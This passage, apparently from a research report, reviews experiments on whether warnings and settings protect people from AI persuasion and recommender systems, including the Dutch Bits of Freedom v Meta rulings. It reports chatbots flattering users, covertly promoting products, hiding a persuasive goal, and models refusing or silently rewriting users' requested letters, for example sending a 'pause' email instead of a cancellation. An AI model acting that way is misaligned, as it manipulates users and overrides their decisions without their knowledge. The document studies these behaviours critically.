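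In one of the experiments, which Cheng and colleagues first described in a 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, which is why Cheng and colleagues discuss dependence.

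Participants described the two versions as objective about equally often. Stanford Report takes this to suggest that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. But in this experiment each version took the side the researchers had assigned to it, so neither was clearly more objective. The design also doesn't separate how much of the one-point gap came from flattery and how much from the other chatbot's criticism.

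### Labels that left the influence in place

Salvi and colleagues tested whether warning people would reduce the influence. About two weeks after the first experiment, they told 400 new participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label beside every promoted book. Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% in the first experiment. The difference of 5.7 percentage points could be due to chance.

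The average detection score rose to 35.1%, which is low for people who had the answer printed next to each book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with how the chatbot was arguing. Some of the chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A later stage of the experiment gives this some support. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, then choose again after the researchers had explained the whole scheme. After the explanation, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points both in the labelled group and among people who had seen no label, so the labelled group had apparently learned something new. But most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random from lists of well-liked titles, so a reader who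 saw the label and ignored it may have just decided that the book looked good.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings in their second experiment, in which 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. They warned some participants about the tool's bias before the writing task and others immediately after it. Opinions shifted towards the tool's side, and neither warning reduced the shift.

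Legislation such as California's SB 243 addresses labels for chatbots that people confide in. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such labels on 2,610 people, each of whom discussed a real personal conflict with the agreeable chatbot from the earlier experiments. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the chat stating that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's banner also included the warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group's banner included both of these and a statement that this behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

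The plain AI label had no measurable effect on any outcome measured. The two stronger banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their wish to use it again. But neither reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may offer a false sense of protection.

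Trust fell by only 0.11 to 0.18 of a standard deviation, and the estimated effects on self-rated rightness were not much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.09. The data are compatible with effects on self-rated rightness of up to about 0.2, so the experiment rules out a large protective effect on judgment, but not one as big as the effect on trust.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning leads people to use a readily available control. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions, gave them an AI version of each, and told them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the AI text in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own in 63%. The AI versions made writers seem more confident and their views more extreme to readers who did not know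 which versions were AI-written. Most writers had said they would not want to come across as more extreme.

To test whether writers were unaware of the tool's effect, Röttger and colleagues repeated the task with 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up warning, once before they edited and again before they chose. Some of those warned read that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings did not reliably change how often writers edited the text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues think ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Writers may instead accept the distortion in return for clearer prose. However, the pop-up described only a general tendency, so writers may not have known which of their sentences would strike a stranger as extreme, or what to change.

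### Warnings that removed half the influence or more

Other experiments had much better results. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested that kind of disclosure against a fuller one. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies and had been instructed to hide its persuasive goal.

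Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label could hardly have helped, because at least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label later remembered seeing one.

A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions: the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its purpose. In this group, support rose by only 6.3 points. Participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier and did not end the conversation early. Since the three pieces of information appeared together, the experiment cannot show which of them reduced the chatbot's influence.

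Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result with "persuasion knowledge", a 1994 theory by the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright. According to the theory, people learn to recognise attempts to persuade them and respond more critically when they do. On this theory, a disclosure helps when it reveals an intention that people had not guessed, but "This is an AI" does not reveal any intention.

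Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, began from the same theory but used a far less specific warning. Before talking with a chatbot, participants read that language models can sound confident, can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate", and may present one side of an issue selectively. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with the chatbot. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions. The chatbot argued against the person's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

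Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning cut the change in attitudes by 48.1%. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI overall.

The largest reduction in influence came from warnings that appeared during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, recruited 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking the tag highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and explained what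 hidden aim it might serve. Participants who received these warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale, 78% less than the 15.3 points for those who didn't.

Companies could not simply add these flags to a product, because Smith and colleagues based them on a tactic the chatbot committed to before writing each reply. When two human annotators tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. An independent app monitoring someone's conversations would have only the text. The experiment also had no group that received the opening notice without the flags, so the notice alone may have produced much of the effect.

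Even when participants could see the flags, 40.5% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants disputed the content of its messages about six times as often as its motives. The flags lowered their opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than they lowered their stated intention to follow its advice. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system.

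### Comparing 14% with 48%

The results for books and for politics look less far apart in percentage points than they do as shares of the influence. Among shoppers, the chatbot raised sponsored choices from a chance rate of 20% to 61.2%, an influence of 41.2 points. The label removed 5.7 of those points:

5.7 ÷ (61.2 − 20) = 5.7 ÷ 41.2 ≈ 14%

The choice of baseline makes little difference here. The label removed 15% of the effect when measured from the 22.4% of people who chose a sponsored book on the search page, while the political warning removed about 48%. The standard errors imply that the label might have removed anywhere from nothing to 30%. The range for the political warning is 36.8% to 59.5%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

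A similar but rougher calculation is possible for sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues had no group with a less agreeable chatbot, so the size of the influence has to come from Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. In that experiment, the gap in how right participants rated themselves was about 0.6 of a standard deviation, judging by its confidence interval. A banner that reduced the gap by 0.08 of a standard deviation would have removed about an eighth of it.

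These percentages are only loosely comparable. A warning that made everyone slightly more sceptical would show up on the attitude scale but might not change which book any shopper chose. A rating is also easy to adjust, and some people who have just read that a chatbot was trying to persuade them may report less change to avoid looking gullible. The labelled and unlabelled shoppers also took part in separate experiments.

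Orchinik and Rand got the 48% by working out a percentage for each of 32 comparisons and averaging them. On a 100-point scale, the average shift without the warning was 8.4 points, and the warning removed about 2 of those. That is a 24% reduction, which presumably differs from the 48% because the averages weight the two experiments differently. Since the chatbot mostly argued against people's first answers, some of the 8.4 points may also be the ordinary drift of extreme answers towards the middle. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these percentages show.

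### Why some warnings work

| Experiment | Influence | What people learned | Change in the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Chatbot promoting random books | Which books were sponsored | About 14% less; may be chance |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Biased autocomplete | The tool was biased | No reduction |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable chatbot, personal conflict | It may agree when they are wrong | No reliable reduction |
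| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chatbot arguing for a policy | It was an AI | No reduction |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same chatbot | Its position, method and orders to conceal its goal | About half |
| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbot arguing about politics | People can prompt AI to persuade | About 48% less |
| Smith and colleagues | Chatbot with a harmful hidden aim | Which replies used which tactics | 78% less |

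These experiments differ in several ways at once, so the best way to test an explanation for the pattern is to look for results that fit it poorly.

Warnings may work against arguments but not against flattery, though the evidence is mixed. Someone who expects a one-sided argument can look for the other side, but flattery contains no such claim to check. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and their banners did not change that feeling. They cite earlier research in which flattery still influenced people who knew it was insincere. However, Smith and colleagues' chatbot could also use flattery and other emotional tactics, and the flags reduced its influence more than any other warning did. In Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, half of the chatbots used emotional appeals instead of facts, and the warning's effect did not differ detectably between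 the two groups of chatbots.

Whether a warning helps may depend more on the direction of the influence than on the technique. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot mostly argued against what people already thought, so the warning gave them a reason to keep their view. A sycophantic chatbot reinforces what people already think, so heeding a warning means giving up a flattering belief about themselves, which few people are eager to do. Ibrahim and colleagues mention an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warnings also failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots produced in political discussions, which suggests that a political topic is not what makes warnings effective. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure worked differently for people who already supported the policy, which does not fit this explanation well.

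Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that warnings about sycophancy fail because of the third-person effect, people's tendency to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. A user can agree that chatbots flatter people and still think that this one is right about his quarrel with his sister. Many of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants likewise denied that the tool had influenced them. The effect may help explain why sycophancy warnings fail, but it can't by itself explain why the political warnings worked and these didn't. The political warnings were just as general, so the effect should have weakened them too.

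Another possibility is that warnings help only when people can see a persuader. In a chat, the argument comes from someone else, so a warned person can treat it with suspicion. Autocomplete puts the argument into the person's own unfinished sentence. Williams-Ceci, whom Dolan interviewed, suggests that people might then adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or simply have the tool's arguments fresh in mind. A warning does little to interrupt any of these processes. This explanation accounts well for why warnings failed with autocomplete, where the topics were as political as Orchinik and Rand's. It does not explain the bookshop result, where the chatbot was clearly a separate party.

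The shoppers had no existing view to defend. Most people have some opinion on immigration or housing before a chatbot raises it, but hardly anyone has one on a novel they have never heard of. The shoppers also could not easily discount the chatbot's advice, because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. As Saghai argued about nudges in general, people with settled preferences are the most likely to notice that something is pushing them away from those preferences.

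The results so far suggest that a warning helps when the influence goes against something the person already thinks and the person can recognise it as somebody else's argument. The three successful warnings mostly meet both conditions. Even Smith and colleagues' participants, who discussed subjects they felt unsure about, began by mildly disbelieving the claim the chatbot argued for. Among the failures, the shoppers had no prior view, the essay writers saw no separate persuader, and the people with personal conflicts heard what they wanted to hear. This explanation was made to fit a handful of experiments, so it needs a direct test. Researchers could give the same warning to people whose chatbot argues for their existing view and to people whose chatbot argues against it.

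If the account is right, warnings are poorly suited to the late-night companion. Telling its user that the app is an AI is useless because he already knows. A notice about the timing of its messages might help him in the first week, but probably not once he looks forward to them. Such a warning may also be hard to write. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's instructions because a person had written them, and Smith and colleagues could read their chatbot's plan. An app that learned its timing from millions of replies may have no text that states the intention. The company could still disclose that it rewards the app for minutes of conversation, but users would have to work out for themselves how that affects a particular message.

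### Warnings and persuasion that helps people

A warning strong enough to protect people from manipulation may also make them less receptive to good advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot relied on facts and evidence, yet they estimate that the disclosure weakened its effect on all 60 policies, whatever their merits. Participants who saw the disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that disclosure could have the same effects for a government using a chatbot to inform the public.

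Part of that loss of persuasive power may have been a reaction to the secrecy. The card revealed that the campaign had told its chatbot to hide its goal, which is a good reason to think less of a campaign. If a health service's chatbot began by saying that the service wanted people to get vaccinated, there would be no such instruction to reveal. The experiment does not show how much persuasive power that chatbot would lose.

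People who discount all AI advice because some of it is flattery stand to lose a good deal. Orchinik and Rand note that conversations with chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the standard model was measurably sycophantic, yet consulting it made people's answers more accurate on average when the question had a correct answer.

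Suppose one chatbot talks 10 people in 100 out of a false belief, another talks 10 in 100 into one, and a general warning halves both effects. If the two chatbots are equally common and the beliefs equally important, the warning has no net benefit, because it prevents five false beliefs and leaves five others uncorrected. It helps overall only where harmful persuasion is more common or does more damage. A warning that made people more discerning would help almost anywhere, because it would reduce the harmful effect more than the helpful one.

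Orchinik and Rand found that general trust in AI held steady, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people did not start dismissing everything a chatbot tells them. But they tested only political persuasion and left helpful persuasion to later work. Smith and colleagues' flags look more selective because they mark only particular replies, but every chatbot in that experiment had a harmful aim. A proper test would randomly assign people to an accurate or a misleading chatbot, with or without the warning, and check whether the warning widens the gap between the two chatbots' influence.

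Disclosure probably weakens persuasion least when people have chosen to be persuaded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research on advertising in which disclosure added little when the persuasive intent was already obvious. Someone who installs an app to help them go to bed at eleven already knows its purpose, so a notice that it will try to get them off their phone should not make it less effective.

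## Whether a control can be found, stays set and works

A person who wants to stop an influence they have noticed still needs a control that works. Suppose an Instagram user would rather see her friends' posts in chronological order than a feed ranked by her past behaviour. She has to find the setting, and the app has to keep it as she left it. The setting also has to change what the app shows her, and using it should not make other things she needs, such as her messages, harder to reach. A setting can fail at any of these points even when the company truthfully tells users that they have a choice.

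In *Bits of Freedom v Meta*, Dutch courts ruled on how easy such a setting must be to find on Facebook and Instagram, and on whether the apps may undo it. The rulings did not cover what people lose by using it.

### What European law requires

Article 38 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) requires very large platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not use profiling. The home feed, short videos and comments each need their own option. This is usually a feed of posts from accounts the person follows, newest first.

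Article 27(3) requires platforms that offer several ways of ordering content to let users choose and change their preferred one at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the section of the app where the ranking happens, so a switch deep in the account settings is not enough.

Article 25 of the DSA bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Designers call these "dark patterns". *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (DLA Piper, 2025) cites a recital (a passage that guides how courts read the articles) covering practices that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". Under this wording nobody has to prove intent, whereas Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if someone hides it deliberately. A company could therefore break the rule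 without intending to mislead anyone, for example by testing two menus and keeping the one that fewer people used to leave the profiled feed.

### How Meta hid and reset the unprofiled feed

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta in September 2025. Meta had offered chronological feeds since March 2022, and about 9.9 million people in the Netherlands used Facebook and 8.2 million used Instagram. Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), a summary of the summons, describes where users had to look for the chronological feeds. The summary is the claimant's account, but the courts accepted most of it.

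| Part of the app | Where the unprofiled option was in 2025 | Did the courts find it accessible enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home page on Android | Behind the Instagram logo, with no sign that the logo opened a menu | No |
| Instagram home page on iPhone | Behind a small "v" next to the words "For you" | Yes |
| Facebook home page | In a separate settings menu | No |
| Reels, the short-video section of both apps | Not directly accessible | No |
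| Comments | At the top of each comment section | Yes |

People who found the option could not keep it on. When they closed and reopened the app, it showed them the profiled feed again. If they switched the comments under one post to chronological order, the comments under the next post went back to Meta's ranking. The chronological feed also lacked direct messages and the overview of recent activity, so users who wanted either had to return to the profiled feed and lost the setting.

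A reset matters more than the few seconds it takes to reverse, because the user has to remember to reverse it every time. Suppose an app returns to the profiled feed whenever it is opened, and a user who opens it ten times a day remembers to switch feeds nine times out of ten. Her chance of remembering every time in a day is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so on most days she is left with the profiled feed at least once. Her chance of remembering every time for a week is 0.9⁷⁰, which is less than one in a thousand.

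### What the Amsterdam courts ordered

On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook and Instagram in Europe, to preserve a user's choice of feed when she moved to another section or restarted the app. The company also had to make the feed that doesn't use profiling directly and easily accessible on the Facebook home page, on Instagram's Android home page and in Reels on both platforms. The court gave it two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

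The judge reasoned that users choose an unprofiled feed deliberately, and that opening another section of the app does not show that they want to reverse that choice. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the conclusion that making people choose "again and again" leads to choice fatigue and infringes their autonomy. Golunova's *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (2025) reports that the court classed resetting the choice as a dark pattern under Article 25. The court thought choice fatigue plausible but did not measure it, which is normal in summary proceedings, where a judge has to decide within days.

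Meta asked for more time, and on 28 October the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025), suspended enforcement until 31 December. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March.

In its main ruling on 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld both orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit after 50 days, and further delay would have added no penalty under the order. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million.

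Bits of Freedom argued that people would not understand that the "v" beside "For you" on the iPhone led to other feeds. The court rejected this argument, finding it sufficiently plausible that users would recognise a common symbol for a drop-down menu. DLA Piper had read the first judgment more strictly, as leaving no room for "detours into menus, logos or gestures". The court's view of the symbol is reasonable, but users can recognise a menu without suspecting that it contains a feed without profiling. Asking a few hundred iPhone users to switch to such a feed and counting how many manage it within a minute would settle the matter.

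### Meta's arguments

Meta's best argument was that it needed more time. According to Fabbri, it first told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months. It later explained that they affected the core of both platforms, had to meet privacy and security rules, and needed testing and approval from Apple and Google. Bits of Freedom thought two weeks was enough, because X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already remembered such choices and Instagram's own website displayed the option openly. The appeal judges accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks, and they later acknowledged that two weeks had not been realistic. Most users had the new design after about three months, so both estimates were well off. Because of the delay, the Netherlands held a parliamentary election on 29 October with the old design still in place.

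Meta had also argued that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri thinks this contradicts Meta's claim that the work would take at least six months, and infers that Meta never meant to comply. That inference seems too strong, because lawyers often offer a court several defences in case one fails, and Meta could have made both arguments sincerely.

Meta also claimed that the ruling threatens the EU's single market and that the matter belongs at European level. In *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025), Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom replies that the DSA gives national courts, national regulators and the European Commission parallel powers. The Dutch government similarly told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in a written answer that the judge had interpreted existing European rules and had not created a stricter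 national one. Meta is right that the result is uneven, since EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) reports that Meta changed the apps only in the Netherlands. But Meta could remove the difference by giving everyone in the EU the Dutch version.

Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that the old design broke the law shortly before the appeal hearing, so the appeal judges did not decide whether a reset is a dark pattern. Meta still disagrees with the finding and plans to contest it in full proceedings. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, quotes the appeal ruling as confirming "continuing unlawful conduct", but the judges wrote "alleged" before that phrase.

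Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reopen the facts. According to Fabbri, a win for Meta might bring the old feed back to the Netherlands. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises Meta because the company's European subsidiary is in Dublin, and it is examining the same design for the whole EU. Its *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) announced inquiries under Articles 25 and 27 on 5 May, with possible fines of up to 6% of turnover. Meta told the Irish Examiner (*Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over 'dark patterns'*) that it disagreed with any suggestion of a breach and had made substantial changes to meet its obligations. The Commission separately made preliminary findings against the addictive design of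 both platforms in July 2026.

Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether Meta had obeyed the Dutch orders, and its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published on 26 August, concludes that Meta now appears to comply with all of them. The two sides still disagree about whether Meta did so on time. Checking was difficult because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different groups of users different versions of a screen. A tester who saw the old menu could not easily tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order, and an ordinary user whose setting disappears has even less chance of finding out why.

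### What people lose by using a setting

The Dutch rulings do not settle how much a platform may take away from people who choose the unprofiled feed. Bits of Freedom complained about the missing messages and other functions, but it had not asked the judge for an order on this, so the judge made none. The appeal judges set the issue aside for the same reason. A company could therefore obey both orders and still make the unprofiled feed worse to use, though another court could find that this breaks Article 25.

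Leaving a profiled feed has some unavoidable drawbacks. A chronological feed may place 20 posts from a shop above news of a cousin's wedding. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Meta could fairly argue that ranking is useful and that some people would miss it. The drop in time spent is harder to interpret, because people may leave a feed sooner if it bores them or if they no longer feel tempted to stay.

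An app can deliver direct messages without profiling anyone, so it does not need to remove them when a user refuses profiling. This suggests a rough rule that a platform may remove only the functions that depend on the data or ranking the user has refused.

Software built to respect refusals shows that the rule is often practical. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) wrote eight small AI agents that carry out everyday tasks and follow the user's privacy settings. One plans a trip to Japan and produces the same itinerary whether or not the settings stop it from saving the trip to a profile and reading the user's past interactions. Another answers a question about blood pressure equally well whether or not it passes the conversation to advertisers. The researchers wanted these demonstrations to succeed, and some functions do need personal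 data: a restaurant adviser with no record that a user is vegetarian will give worse advice. Still, a company that removes a function from people who refuse profiling should be able to explain why the function needs it.

### Whether the setting changes what the system does

A user can see whether a menu exists and whether her choice is still set the next day. It is harder for her to tell whether the choice affected the ranking, because she doesn't know what the feed would have shown her otherwise, and finding out requires a comparison group.

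*Does This Button Work?* (2022), an audit by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons in a controlled experiment. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos, and Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. When a volunteer pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or nothing if the volunteer was in the control group. The researchers then used a model trained on human judgments to count how often YouTube still recommended videos similar to the rejected ones, in a data set of more than 500 million recommendations.

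| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective button left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. YouTube objected that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair reply to part of the finding, because someone who rejects one video about a war may still want news of the war, and the label "Don't recommend channel" does not imply any effect on other channels. The objection is weaker for "Not interested", because most people who press that button presumably expect to see less of the same thing. The numbers are also four years old and come from volunteers who cared enough to install the extension, so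 they do not show how well YouTube's buttons work now.

Newer controls let people describe what they want in words. In December 2025 Instagram began showing some users the topics it had inferred they liked in Reels and letting them type in what they wanted more or less of. Typing "less dieting" is easier than rejecting diet videos one by one, and the list shows people what the system has inferred about them, which they often do not know. But neither a topic control nor a warmth slider on a companion app changes the system's objective. The topic control could be tested with Mozilla's method too, by applying the typed requests for a random half of the people who make them and comparing what the two halves see over the following month.

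Without such a comparison, users are poor judges of whether a control works. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro, Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a social media feed whose settings worked for some people and had random effects for others. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

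Vaccaro and colleagues compare these settings to placebos. The comparison works for satisfaction, but a placebo that relieves pain gives the patient what they wanted, while a setting that does nothing only stops the user from looking for one that works. The finding also weakens the evidence, often cited, that people feel more in control after a company adds a slider, since a slider that did nothing might have produced the same result. Self-blame makes the problem worse, because people who think they set the control wrongly have no reason to complain.

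### Settings in chatbots

AI assistants have many settings, most of them for privacy. In October 2026 Kochar and colleagues read the policies, help pages and developer documents for 30 products from 18 companies, using an AI model to collect the pages and checking each one themselves. They found 788 settings and actions that let users stop or limit what a product does. Some of the controls most relevant to influence were the least common. Only 14 of the 29 products where this control applied let users refuse to have their data sold or shared for advertising. Only 7 of 29 let them refuse analysis of their data for measurement or product improvement, and 6 of 30 let them stop the company's staff and contractors from reading their conversations.

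Only 40% of the settings and actions came with a statement of the default, so many users cannot tell whether they need to act. For refusals that a user has to request from the company, the share was 19%. Labels can also mislead. A person who opens a "temporary" chat may assume that it is deleted when she closes it, but Claude's incognito chats are stored for 30 days, Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and Perplexity's incognito threads for 24 hours. Companies have reasons to keep data briefly, such as detecting abuse, and they state these periods in their documents, but most users will go by the name of the mode.

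Kochar and colleagues audited what companies say their controls do but did not test whether the controls work. Their prototypes show how a control can work as described and still do less than a user would hope. In one, an agent researches a phone across eight publishers' websites and tells them with every request that the user refuses logging. The publishers that honour the refusal stop recording her, but the AI provider's own log of her searches is almost unchanged. In another, software still infers from a person's searches that she may be anxious or short of money, and the setting only prevents it from saving the inference. Such a setting would not stop the late-night companion app from guessing that a user's mood is low and sending a message within minutes.

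An update can undo a user's choice without changing the setting. Another prototype starts with a user who has agreed to let a productivity assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, the company adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks behaviour. Her settings page looks the same, but both tools can run as soon as the update arrives unless something checks them against her original consent.

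Kochar and colleagues limit their work to data and acknowledge that a system can respect every privacy setting and still undermine a person's autonomy through leading or suggestive replies. The only control most chatbot users have over that kind of influence is to tell the chatbot what they want.

### Changing direction in a conversation

An instruction typed into a chat can fail much like a setting that resets. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied what happens when people change their minds after a long conversation with an AI model. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the removal of an employee called Alex. In some runs the executive defended the removal throughout, or wavered before returning to that view, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others the executive came to regret the removal, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's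 return.

Across 270 of these conversations, six models supplied the requested text in 197. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 of its runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4. When five of the models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the resistance came from the conversation history. Of the 197 texts, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, often an apology or more conciliatory wording.

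In a second scenario, a founder talked through the risks of listing a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision. The models withheld the email in 45 cases, and in 36 they wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead.

Such refusals are sometimes acceptable. The executive reversed a serious decision without giving a reason, and a good human assistant might well have asked for one before drafting the letter. Yang did not test how the models respond when users give a reason, and all six models now have successors. Rewriting the decision is harder to defend, because it takes the choice away from a user who may not notice.

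Yang tested how often people catch such a change with 360 American adults and a scripted assistant. Everyone first helped write a letter recommending an investment. After a major backer pulled out, they all chose to withdraw completely and asked for a cancellation letter. When the assistant wrote one, 53 of 60 people sent it. Another 60 people received a letter that only suspended the investment, and nothing pointed out the difference. Of these, 45 sent the suspension letter, 7 obtained and sent a real cancellation, and 8 sent nothing. They rated the assistant as questioning their decision about as little as people whose assistant had obeyed (2.57 against 2.52 on a seven-point scale).

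It is unclear how many of the 45 had missed the change. Afterwards, 34 of them said they now wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 still wanted to cancel. But 26 of the 60 people with the obedient assistant also said at the end that they preferred suspension, so the wish to cancel was not very firm to begin with. The money was also imaginary, and people might read a letter about their own savings more carefully.

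Open resistance had the opposite effect. In the groups whose assistant challenged the decision or asked permission to comment on it, between 47% and 61% sent a letter, and every letter was a true cancellation. People who could see the disagreement were able to insist, though many gave up or reconsidered. Yang recommends that an assistant tell the user, outside the document, about any material departure from the request and get their approval. This would make hidden changes visible, though it would occasionally interrupt the user.

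The late-night companion could fail in both ways. If its user writes "please stop messaging me at night" after three months of welcoming the messages, the app may treat the request as a passing mood. It might argue, which the user would notice, or it might agree and then send a message at 22.55 on the grounds that this is evening. Yang's experiments covered single long conversations, so it is not yet known whether memory stored over months has the same effect. If it does, everything users have told the app works like a setting, but they have no menu for changing it.

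### What low use can prove

Even a setting that passes every test helps only the people who use it, and there is little public evidence on how many do. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control they now have, but gives no figures. The Commission also seems not to know, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a recommender system that doesn't use profiling.

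If the numbers turn out to be low, companies may conclude that people prefer the profiled feed. Some surely do. But the same number can arise in another way. Suppose that 30% of users would prefer an unprofiled feed. Half of them know that one exists, half of those find the menu, and a third of those keep switching back after every reset. Then

30% × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 2.5%

of all users will be on the unprofiled feed at any time. A platform where only 2.5% of people wanted it, and all of them could find and keep it, would report the same figure.

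Defaults lower the number further, even when switching is easy. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when they had to choose with no default. A researcher who saw only the opt-in figure would have concluded that most people did not want to donate. The choice was hypothetical, and feeds may not follow the same pattern, since most people might say they like the profiled feed if asked a neutral question. But the experiment shows that take-up under an opt-in default can be a bad measure of what people would choose.

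High use of a control would not by itself show that it changes the feed. Vaccaro and colleagues' results imply that people may adopt a control and feel better for it even when it does nothing.

Meta probably has the data for a better estimate. In January 2026 it made the unprofiled option easier to find and keep in the Netherlands but not in the rest of the EU. If the share of people using it rose sharply in the Netherlands and didn't change in Belgium, the earlier low figure was largely due to the design. If the Dutch share barely changed, the menus and resets mattered less than Bits of Freedom supposed, although the profiled feed was still the default and many people may not have heard about the change. To separate preference from inertia, Meta could show a random group of users both feeds for a week each, ask them to pick one with neither selected in advance, and check a few months later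 how many had switched.

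## Leaving a companion that asks the user to stay

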